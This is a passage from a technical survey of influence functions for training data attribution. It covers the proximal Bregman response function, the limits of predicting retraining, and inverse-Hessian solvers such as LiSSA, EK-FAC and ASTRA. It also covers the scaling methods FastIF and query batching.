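In further tests on a digit classifier, stronger weight decay reduced all five parts, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. Depth had no strong effect, unlike in the Iris experiments of Basu and colleagues. More damping made the formula easier to compute accurately but widened the proximity gap.

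### The question that the damped formula answers

Bae and colleagues next define a training problem that leaves out the three gaps. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the network's output for input $x_i$. The new parameters are the solution to

$$\theta^{\mathrm{PBRF}}_{-k}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)-\frac1n L(z_k,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

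This is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, for removing example $k$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far an output $y$ has moved from its old value $y^s$. If $\ell(y,t_i)$ is the loss on output $y$ when the correct label is $t_i$, then

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell(y,t_i)-\ell(y^s,t_i)-\nabla_y\ell(y^s,t_i)^\top(y-y^s)$$

With half the squared error as the loss, this simplifies to $\frac12(y-y^s)^2$, and the label disappears. In classification, the first term likewise trains the network to reproduce its own predicted probabilities instead of the original labels. The existing network already does this, so training on the first term alone would change nothing. The second term raises the loss on example $k$, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values.

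The damped influence function is a linear approximation to the solution:

$$\theta^{\mathrm{PBRF}}_{-k}\approx\theta^s+\frac1n(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_k,\theta^s)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that ignores the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. The formula estimates how the query's loss would change if we made the existing network slightly worse at one example while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

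The next table shows how well influence functions predicted changes in test loss on a tenth of MNIST, again as Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained network | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

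Each figure is uncertain because only 20 removals were tested per network, but the estimates clearly match the PBRF far better than they match either kind of retraining. Basu and colleagues reported higher correlations with continued training for some of the same networks, probably in part because they removed top-ranked images, whose effects are easier to detect than the effects of random ones.

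The match with the PBRF is weaker evidence than it looks. Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF so that the influence function would be its linear approximation. A high correlation between the two shows that this approximation is accurate, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. The PBRF also depends on λ, which the user chooses. Someone who asks what a model would have been like without a publisher's books is asking about retraining from scratch, and influence estimates have a near-zero correlation with the results of retraining.

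In a separate experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference between the results. This cancels the effect of longer training without using the PBRF. On four data sets, the difference had a Spearman correlation of 0.52 to 0.75 with the influence function's estimates, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary continued training. Part of the apparent failure of influence functions therefore came from a test that mixed the effect of removing an example with the effect of longer training.

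The PBRF may also be enough for finding errors in the data. In a set of digits where 10% of the images had random labels, the 20% of images with the highest PBRF self-influence included more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions did similarly well.

### How long a prediction lasts

When Bae and colleagues retrained from scratch, they reused the same initial parameters and, for the original length of training, the same order of batches. Different random seeds therefore can't account for most of the mismatch. Schioppa and colleagues offer another reason why removing one example can lead to a very different network. A small change in the parameters alters the next gradient, which alters the parameters further, and the difference can keep growing. If an example's weight changes by ε, they prove that after $T$ steps

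$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\le C\,\varepsilon\,S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),\qquad S=\sum_{s<T}\eta_s$$

Here $\eta_s$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of step $s$. The constant $C$ limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and $A$ limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters.

This is only an upper limit, so they tested it in practice. They took partly trained versions of BERT, an older language model, and of a ResNet, and continued training each one twice, once with extra weight on 16 training examples and once without. The batches and all random choices were identical in both runs. The distance between the two versions grew exponentially with $S$, quickly at first and then more slowly.

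Influence estimates became less accurate as the networks diverged. Schioppa and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of single training examples and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence scores computed at the start. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the beginning and declined steadily.

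They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of only a limited amount of further training, and that researchers shouldn't test them against retraining from scratch. Within this limit, they suggest using influence functions to correct wrong predictions. For each wrong prediction, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and trained for at most 50 more steps. On BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the same class. On the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

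### Many training runs instead of one

Schioppa and colleagues followed individual runs. An example's average effect over many runs may be predictable even if its effect on any one run is not. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence differently on this basis.

The random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the batches, and the resulting differences between networks can hide the effect of a single example. Suppose removing an example raises the query's average loss by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. If the losses are normally distributed, comparing one run with the example and one without it gives the wrong sign about 47% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the effect takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. If the effect is ten times smaller, it takes 80,000 of each.

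An estimator can't predict such chance differences, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that it shouldn't have to. They treat a trained network as one draw from a distribution of possible networks and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. One can compare the means, as the linear datamodeling score does, or compare the variances or the whole distributions. In a small regression problem, removing one data point hardly changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs, so a measure of average influence would have missed most of that point's effect.

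One study compared predicted and measured leave-one-out effects for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For single runs, the correlation was close to zero because noise hid the signal. When the effects were averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9, even though the original and retrained networks used independently chosen seeds. However, the predictions came from differentiating through the whole training run, so the result doesn't show that influence functions would do as well.

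Mlodozeniec and colleagues connect the two methods with a theorem. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as example $k$ loses weight. Averaged over the random choice of batch, each training step updates it roughly as follows:

$$r_{t+1}\approx r_t+\eta_t\big(\nabla L(z_k,\theta_t)-H_t\,r_t\big)$$

The gradient is the direct effect of giving the example less weight at this step, and the term with the Hessian $H_t$ carries forward the effects of earlier steps. If the network settles into a local minimum, $r_t$ stops changing once the two terms cancel, at $r=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_k,\theta)$. Multiplying by $1/n$ gives the influence function's estimate of the change in the parameters.

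This argument doesn't require the loss to be convex. Runs with different seeds may end in different minima, and each minimum has its own influence function. Shifting every trained network by its own influence estimate gives an approximate sample of the networks that training without the example would produce. The Hessian doesn't need to be invertible either, because the theorem uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores flat directions. Movement in those directions depends on the history of the run and the formula can't capture it, but it barely affected the predictions in the concrete experiments.

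The theorem still requires the network to converge to a local minimum with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* points out that methods that differentiate through the training run avoid this requirement. On the concrete dataset, the influence function's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those methods' predictions, but only late in training.

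### How much of the failure is noise

Noise is a plausible explanation for the ImageNet result, where two extra passes through the data substantially changed a query's loss. But it can't explain why the correlation was only 0.51 for the Iris network trained without weight decay. Basu and colleagues continued from that network's trained parameters and used every example at every step, so the retraining involved no random choices.

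The answer is less clear for the experiments of Bae and colleagues. They fixed the seed, but if small changes grow exponentially, the difference between a single pair of runs may still be a poor estimate of an example's average effect. They might have found a relationship by averaging over many seeds. The *LoRIF* test on GPT-2 small did average over many seeds, and it found a correlation of 0.40, well above zero but far below the 0.9 on the concrete data.

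The exponential growth is also a problem for the theorem, which assumes that $r_t$ stays bounded throughout training. This may hold for a network that settles into a minimum as its learning rate shrinks. But Schioppa and colleagues found no sign of such a bound in the networks they studied partway through training, and many networks in use were also not trained to convergence.

The theorem also concerns slight changes in weight, and removing an example completely can have a different effect. In the two-parameter model, the second example keeps the minimum at $a=2$, $b=0$ as long as it has any weight, and the other minima appear only when its weight reaches zero. The influence function therefore gives it an influence of 0 for every seed, but the average influence measured by retraining from scratch is at least 1 if the starting values vary symmetrically around zero.

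## Computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product

A network with a million parameters is tiny by current standards, but its Hessian has a trillion entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by eight. Fortunately, influence functions need only the product of the inverse and the query's gradient $g$:

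$$u=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$$

Here λ is the damping, and $u$ is a list of just a million numbers. Some methods find $u$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Hessian, while others replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix that is easy to invert.

### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The Hessian times a vector $v$ gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. We can therefore estimate it from two gradients at nearby points:

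$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla R(\theta+\delta v)-\nabla R(\theta-\delta v)}{2\delta}$$

For the loss $a^2+3ab$, the gradient is $(2a+3b,\;3a)$. Raising $a$ by 1 changes the gradient by $(2, 3)$, which is the Hessian times the vector $(1, 0)$, or the Hessian's first column. This doesn't require computing the second column. Automatic differentiation computes Hessian-vector products exactly, takes a small multiple of the time needed for one gradient, and needs memory for only a few vectors the length of the parameter list.

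### Conjugate gradients

Write $M=H+\lambda I$. If $M$ has only positive eigenvalues, solving $Mu=g$ is the same as minimising $\frac12u^\top Mu-g^\top u$, because the gradient of this expression is $Mu-g$. Ordinary gradient descent would get there slowly, since a step that helps in one direction can undo progress in another. The method of conjugate gradients chooses its directions to avoid this. It starts with $u_0=0$ and $r_0=d_0=g$, then repeats four updates:

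$$\alpha_k=\frac{r_k^\top r_k}{d_k^\top Md_k},\qquad u_{k+1}=u_k+\alpha_kd_k$$

$$r_{k+1}=r_k-\alpha_kMd_k,\qquad d_{k+1}=r_{k+1}+\frac{r_{k+1}^\top r_{k+1}}{r_k^\top r_k}\,d_k$$

The vector $r_k$ is the remaining error, $g-Mu_k$. The step length $\alpha_k$ minimizes the objective along the direction $d_k$. The last update chooses the new direction so that $d_{k+1}^\top Md_k=0$, so moving along it does not undo earlier progress.

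In exact arithmetic, this method finishes after at most $p$ iterations for $p$ parameters, and a good approximation often takes far fewer. But each iteration needs a Hessian-vector product over all the training data. Random batches would take less compute, but the search directions stay conjugate only if $M$ is fixed. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that the method struggles when $M$ changes between iterations.

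### LiSSA

The faster solver that Koh and Liang used is LiSSA, short for "linear time stochastic second-order algorithm". It relies on the geometric series $1/h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$, which has a matrix version. One computes it by starting with $u_0=g$ and repeating

$$u_j=g+(I-H)\,u_{j-1}$$

For one parameter with a curvature of 0.5 and $g=1$, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The estimate starts at 1, then becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, then 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, then 1.875, and each step halves the remaining distance to 2. In a network, the same process happens separately along each of the Hessian's main directions.

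Each step only adds a correction, so it can use the Hessian of a random batch, or even of one example, instead of the full Hessian. For their digit classifier, Koh and Liang ran 5,000 single-example steps 10 times and averaged the results. This took 50,000 products with single-example Hessians, fewer than the 55,000 needed for one iteration of conjugate gradients. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

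### When the recursion diverges

If the curvature is 3 instead of 0.5, the recursion gives 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, never approaching the correct value of 1/3. The usual remedy is to shrink the curvature by a scaling factor α:

$$u_j=g+\big(I-\alpha(\tilde H_j+\lambda I)\big)\,u_{j-1}$$

Here $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $j$. The recursion now approaches $\frac1\alpha(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, so the final result must be multiplied by α. With α = 0.25 and no damping, the sequence 1, 1.25, 1.3125, … converges to 4/3, and multiplying by α gives 1/3.

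The same α applies in every direction, so it must be small enough for the sharpest one, which slows convergence in flat directions. Where the scaled curvature is 0.001, the error shrinks by only 0.1% per step, and getting within 1% of the answer takes about 4,600 steps. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of iterations. Stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the chosen damping.

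Negative curvature is worse because it makes the values grow without limit. If the scaled curvature is −0.1, for example, each step multiplies them by 1.1. Enough damping prevents this growth and speeds up convergence in flat directions, but it changes the answer.

Batches that are too small can also cause divergence. Suppose two-thirds of the examples have no curvature in some direction and the rest have a curvature of 2.4, so the average is 0.8 and the correct inverse is 1.25. With one random example per step, each step multiplies the mean squared error by ⅔ × 1² + ⅓ × (1 − 2.4)², or about 1.3, so individual runs swing more and more widely even though the average over many runs approaches 1.25. With two examples per step, the factor falls to about 0.7 and the swings stay bounded.

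Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, turned this into rules for choosing the settings, which engineers had mostly found by trial and error. If $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ the sum of all of them, the rules are

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{h_{\max}+\lambda},\qquad \text{batch size}\ge\frac{C\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)}{h_{\max}},\qquad \text{steps}\approx\frac{2}{\alpha\lambda}$$

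with $C$ around 2. They apply to the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues, and both quantities can be estimated from matrix-vector products alone. For ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu recommend batches of at least 100 images and 150 steps. For Llama-1, an early open language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend at least 50 tokens, which is less than one typical sequence, and 1,000 steps.

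These step counts assume damping of 5. With damping of 0.01 and the same α, the third rule would give 400,000 steps for Llama-1. The large damping makes the calculation practical, but the method then treats all directions with curvature well below 5 almost alike.

Klochkov and Liu tested their settings on two ResNets by comparing LiSSA with the PBRF, the training problem that damped influence functions approximate. For some of the 25 training images, the two agreed closely across 500 test images. For others, both gave influences too small to distinguish from zero. For the rest, both gave large influences but disagreed, possibly because retraining moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to hold.

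### Arnoldi iteration

LiSSA has to be rerun for every query. Arnoldi iteration computes Hessian-vector products only once, to find the directions in which the loss curves most. It starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies the newest vector by the Hessian, each time removing the parts parallel to all the earlier vectors. After $m$ products, the Hessian restricted to the span of these vectors is an $m\times m$ matrix, which is easy to diagonalise.

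In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2022), Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues keep the $k$ eigenvectors $v_j$ with the largest eigenvalues $h_j$ and ignore the rest:

$$I(i,q)\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\big(v_j^\top\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)\big)\big(v_j^\top\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta)\big)}{h_j}$$

Each gradient shrinks to $k$ numbers, so comparing a query with many training examples is fast. But storing 100 eigenvectors takes 400 gigabytes for a model with a billion parameters. The method also discards the flat directions, where the inverse Hessian is largest.

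### The Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC and EK-FAC

An example's loss curves for two reasons: the loss is a curved function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. Let $J_i$ hold the first derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and let $C_i$ hold the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_iJ_i^\top C_iJ_i}_{G}+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k e_{ik}\,\nabla^2f_k(\theta,x_i)$$

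where $e_{ik}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the first sum. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, explain when the second sum is negligible: when the network fits every example so well that each $e_{ik}$ is close to zero, or when it is so wide that its outputs are nearly linear in the parameters.

$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so it needs further simplification before anyone can invert it. K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, first ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, let $a$ be the inputs and $s$ the error signals, meaning the derivatives of the log-probability of a label with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient of the weight from input $i$ to output $j$ is then $a_is_j$, and the block contains averages of products of four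 such numbers. K-FAC treats inputs and error signals as independent and averages them separately:

$$G_\ell=\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\otimes ss^\top\big]\approx\mathbb E\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[ss^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The labels used to compute $s$ should be sampled randomly from the network's own predictions, since the true labels give a different matrix.

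The inverse of $A\otimes S$ is $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$, so one only has to invert $A$ and $S$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full block would take up 4 terabytes, while $A$ and $S$ together hold 2 million numbers, or 8 megabytes. To multiply the inverse by a gradient, one arranges the gradient as a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $V$ and computes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has one weight, and $a^2$ and $s^2$ are each 0 for half of the examples and 2 for the other half. If both are 2 for the same examples, the true curvature, which is the average of $a^2s^2$, is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gives 1 × 1 = 1. If each is 2 only when the other is 0, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 1.

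The eigenvalue-corrected form, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each one. If $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ hold the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, the corrected eigenvalues are the mean squared gradients in those directions:

$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\big((Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top(a\otimes s)\big)_i^2\Big]$$

This fixes the one-weight example completely. In a larger layer, it corrects the amount of curvature along K-FAC's directions, but those may not be the true main directions. The correction needs another pass through the data and one more stored number per weight. Hong and colleagues note that the added computation and storage are small enough that researchers have computed influence functions for language models with about 50 billion parameters. According to Klochkov and Liu, that work covered only the models' multilayer perceptrons (blocks of fully connected layers)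 and left out the attention layers.

### A closed form for low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning freezes a trained model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, it has 65,536 parameters, compared with nearly 17 million in the original matrix.

DataInf, a 2024 method for models trained this way, works on one layer at a time and uses the training gradients $g_i$ to approximate the curvature. It then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

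$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_ig_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big(g_ig_i^\top+\lambda I\big)^{-1}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\frac{g_ig_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}\Big)$$

The second step is exact and uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a single outer product is added to it. *HyperINF* (2024) notes that a closed form like this greatly reduces the computation. Multiplying the inverse by a query's gradient takes only dot products, with no iteration and no stored matrix.

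The first step can introduce a large error. For example, suppose there are 1,000 mutually orthogonal training gradients, each with a squared length of 1,000, and the damping λ is 0.1. The curvature along each gradient is 1, so the damped inverse should be about 0.91, but the closed form gives 9.99, which is almost the value it would give with no curvature (1/λ = 10). A layer can't have more mutually orthogonal gradients than parameters, so this particular error is less of a danger in the small layers of low-rank fine-tuning.

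The table compares the methods' computational requirements, ignoring constant factors, for $p$ parameters, $n$ training examples and batches of size $b$. The figures for EK-FAC assume a fixed number of square layers of equal size. All the methods then need the training examples' gradients to compute scores, and the table excludes this step.

| Method | One-off preparation | Memory | Work per query |
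|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | $np^2+p^3$ | $p^2$ | $p^2$ |
| Conjugate gradients | None | $p$ | $np$ per iteration |
| LiSSA | None | $p$ | $bp$ per iteration |
| Arnoldi with $k$ directions | At least $k$ Hessian-vector products | $kp$ | $kp$ |
| EK-FAC | Two passes through the data, then $p^{3/2}$ | $p$ | $p^{3/2}$ |
| DataInf | None | $p$ | $np$ |

### ASTRA

EK-FAC answers each query quickly, but no amount of extra computation removes its error. LiSSA can approach the exact answer, but slowly. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduced ASTRA, which combines the two by using EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a rough inverse that rescales each step of an iterative solver:

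$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k-g\big]$$

$P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping, and $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix for a random batch. The bracket measures how far the current answer is from solving the equation. If $u_0=0$, $\alpha=1$, and the two damping values are equal, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it.

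Suppose the true curvature is 0.5, EK-FAC estimates 0.4, and there is no damping. With $g=1$ and α = 1, the first step gives 2.5, the second 1.875 and the third 2.03, close to the correct value of 2. If the true curvature is instead 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0008, the steps give 1,250, 937.5 and about 1,016, approaching the correct value of 1,000 just as quickly. Unconditioned LiSSA would need thousands of steps in this direction. In practice, ASTRA uses a smaller α because random batches make the steps noisy.

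The experiments covered seven combinations of network and data set, including image classifiers and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. To calculate the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the same paper used 100 random halves of each training set, with 10 to 100 training runs per half. EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping, so the comparison isolates solver quality. ASTRA had a higher LDS in almost every setting and reached about 0.5 in many. Averaging the influence scores from several independently trained networks often raised the LDS to 0.6.

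The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC probably scored low there because it makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, much of the benefit appeared only after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training had been the main limitation.

ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations and was much less sensitive than LiSSA to the choice of α. The solver's share of the total compute depends on the task. In the GPT-2 experiment, it ran for 300 iterations with batches of 16, so it processed 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the 4,656 in the training set. With millions of training sequences, computing their gradients would take far more compute than running the solver. But one pass over those gradients can serve many queries at once,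 while the solver has to run separately for each query.

A further experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST computed influence using only the directions whose EK-FAC eigenvalues were above a threshold. Leaving out the flat directions, which have small eigenvalues, considerably lowered the LDS. The unconditioned solver converged early in the sharp directions, and the LDS kept rising as it converged in the flatter ones. These results are evidence against keeping only the sharpest directions, as Arnoldi iteration does, and against stopping LiSSA early.

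Klochkov and Liu suggest that flat directions may matter in language models because sharp directions may represent sentence structure and common words, which many training texts share, while flat ones may represent more specific content. Apart from a constant factor, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient's component along a direction with curvature $h$ by $\lambda/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 5$, the component along a direction with a curvature of 780 shrinks to less than 1% of its size, while one along a direction with a curvature of 0.05 keeps 99%. In a test with ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, applying the inverse generally made unrelated sentences look less similar, so the paraphrases stood out more. This is only suggestive, because the test was tiny and involved no retraining.

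### Whether closer curvature gives closer attribution

Influence functions already rest on assumptions that networks violate, so a more accurate inverse Hessian might not improve their predictions. Hong and colleagues tested this by training small networks, whose exact Hessian they could compute, on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They compared influence estimates with 5,000 retrained models in each setting. Estimates using the exact Hessian or the Gauss–Newton matrix generally had the highest LDS, followed by those using the Gauss–Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller late in training.

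The next table splits the accuracy lost in going from the exact Hessian to K-FAC into four steps, for an eight-layer network. The first figure in each cell is the step's share of the added error in the inverse, and the second is its share of the drop in LDS.

| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of the Hessian | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
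| No interactions between layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

A step's share of the error often differs greatly from its share of the fall in LDS. After 10 epochs, when the network was far from a minimum, switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix added little error but caused most of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring interactions between layers lowered LDS the most. Hong and colleagues conclude that the last step, from EK-FAC to K-FAC, accounts for most of the error and most of the lost accuracy. That step is usually the largest source of error, but it causes less than half of the fall in LDS in all of their settings. An approximation's total error is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms attribution.

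Language models may behave differently. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether each method ranked the sentences highly. K-FAC did best on all four constructions. On facts, it came close behind TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the compressed gradients of the training examples and queries. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, did worst throughout.

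However, Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction. They used compressed gradients and a single random seed, and they measured retrieval instead of the effects of retraining without some of the data, so the correction may still improve predictions of those effects. For retrieval alone, their result suggests that plain K-FAC is enough, which saves a pass through the training data.

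## Searching a large training set: FastIF and compressed gradients

Once a solver has found $u$, the inverse-Hessian-vector product for a query, influence functions still require a gradient for every training example, and computing these can take far longer than the solve. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) timed influence functions on MultiNLI, a collection of about 390,000 sentence pairs that Koh and colleagues also used to compare paid workers. The model was BERT with its first nine layers frozen, which left 14.7 million trainable parameters. One query took more than two hours. The paper's timings for smaller searches imply that the solve took only about 10 minutes of this.

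For a large language model, scanning the training set is the main obstacle. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate that computing a gradient for every sequence in the pretraining data would cost as much as pretraining, or millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. Researchers reduce the cost by scoring only some of the examples, using each gradient for many queries, or storing the gradients compressed.

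### How FastIF works

FastIF first finds the $k$ training examples whose final internal representations in the network are closest to the query's in Euclidean distance. Search libraries do this quickly, and it requires no gradients beyond those used in training. FastIF then computes influence scores for only these $k$ examples.

FastIF also changes the settings of LiSSA, the iterative solver. Engineers usually run LiSSA once, with the largest batch that fits in memory. Guo and colleagues found that a single example per step was enough for their model if they ran 1,000 to 2,000 steps and averaged up to four independent runs to reduce noise.

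Independent runs can go on separate processors, so each GPU computes its own estimate of $u$. These estimates are averaged, and the candidates are then split across the GPUs. The table shows the average time per query over ten queries.

| Candidates | Original solver, 1 GPU | Faster solver, 1 GPU | Faster solver, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 390,000 | Over 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.72 min | 6.61 min | 2.36 min |
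| 1,000 | 10.93 min | 3.13 min | 1.46 min |

The fastest setting is more than 80 times as fast as the full search. Preselection alone makes the search about 10 times as fast. The solver then takes most of the remaining time, which is why the changes to LiSSA matter.

### What the preselection misses

Guo and colleagues ran the full search for 100 queries and checked how many of the most influential examples were among the nearest neighbours. The nearest 50,000 candidates included about 60% of them, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20%. Random selection would have found about 15% and 1.5%, so closeness is a real but weak clue to influence. The fastest setting uses only 1,000 candidates, which are a subset of the 5,000, so it finds at most about 20% of the most influential examples.

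The reported accuracy of FastIF doesn't reflect this loss. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.995 with those of the slower influence function, but the comparison leaves out examples outside the candidate set, because FastIF doesn't score them. The slower function is also an approximation, so a high correlation with it doesn't show that FastIF's scores are accurate.

A small retraining experiment gives more direct evidence. For each of ten queries, Guo and colleagues removed between 1 and 100 of the most helpful or most harmful examples and retrained the model. The query's loss generally rose after they removed helpful examples and fell after they removed harmful ones. FastIF and the full search produced similar changes, and both did better than random removal. FastIF can find some examples that matter, which is enough for many uses. It's less suitable for an audit of whether a particular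 document affected an output, because that document may not be among the candidates.

### Correcting a model's errors

Faster estimates let Guo and colleagues use influence repeatedly during further training to try to improve their MultiNLI model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. In each round, they took 10 validation examples as queries, found training examples that helped the model on those queries, and took one training step on 10 of them. After ten rounds, accuracy on HANS had risen by 5.8 percentage points on average. Training directly on the validation examples raised accuracy by about 2.5 points less, so the improvement didn't come only from having access to those examples.

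Training on harmful examples lowered accuracy, but by a smaller amount. This fits another finding, that a few training examples had a strongly positive influence on wrong predictions while many had a weakly negative one.

The gain was uneven. On the HANS pairs that share the most words, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve. On a set of Amazon reviews, training on helpful examples had little effect, perhaps because the chosen queries didn't represent the test set well. The experiment tests whether additional training on an example helps, not what would have happened without that example.

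### Filtering by text and batching queries

Grosse and colleagues faced the same problem with models of up to 52 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC for the inverse-Hessian-vector products, so the training gradients took up nearly all the remaining computation. Their first solution was to filter the training sequences by the words they shared with the query. They scored the sequences with a version of TF-IDF close to BM25. TF-IDF is a family of keyword scores that give rare words more weight than common ones. They then calculated influence only for the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query.

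The keyword filter introduces a strong bias. If two queries have different influential sequences, the reason may be the filter rather than the model. The filter also removes influential sequences that share an idea with the query but express it in different words, and these are often the ones researchers most want to find. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about filtering by text in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*

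Query batching avoids the need for a filter by computing each training gradient once, taking its dot product with many queries' solutions, and then discarding it. This works because a training gradient doesn't depend on the query. But it is hard to hold all those solutions in memory, since each is as large as the model. Reading them from disk doesn't help, because loading a gradient takes longer than computing it.

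Grosse and colleagues solved this by compressing the queries. In a fully connected layer, each token adds the product of one column vector and one row vector to the gradient matrix, so the gradient for a 20-token answer is a sum of a small number of these products, however large the layer is. Multiplying by the inverse curvature can increase the number of products needed for an exact result, but they found that 32 still approximated it with negligible error in the influence scores. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to about 262,000, so hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

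They could then scan unfiltered data, though not the whole corpus. To decide how much to scan, they fitted a curve to the highest scores in a sample. From this curve they estimated that, for most queries, about 5 million random sequences would contain at least ten as influential as the top ten from the keyword filter. They scanned at least 10 million. This shows that a partial scan can match the filter, but it may miss the most influential sequences in the corpus. A query that arrives after the scan also requires another scan.

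### Random projection

Storing the training gradients would avoid recomputing them for each query, but one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes even at two bytes per number. Random projection shortens the gradients while roughly preserving the dot products between them.

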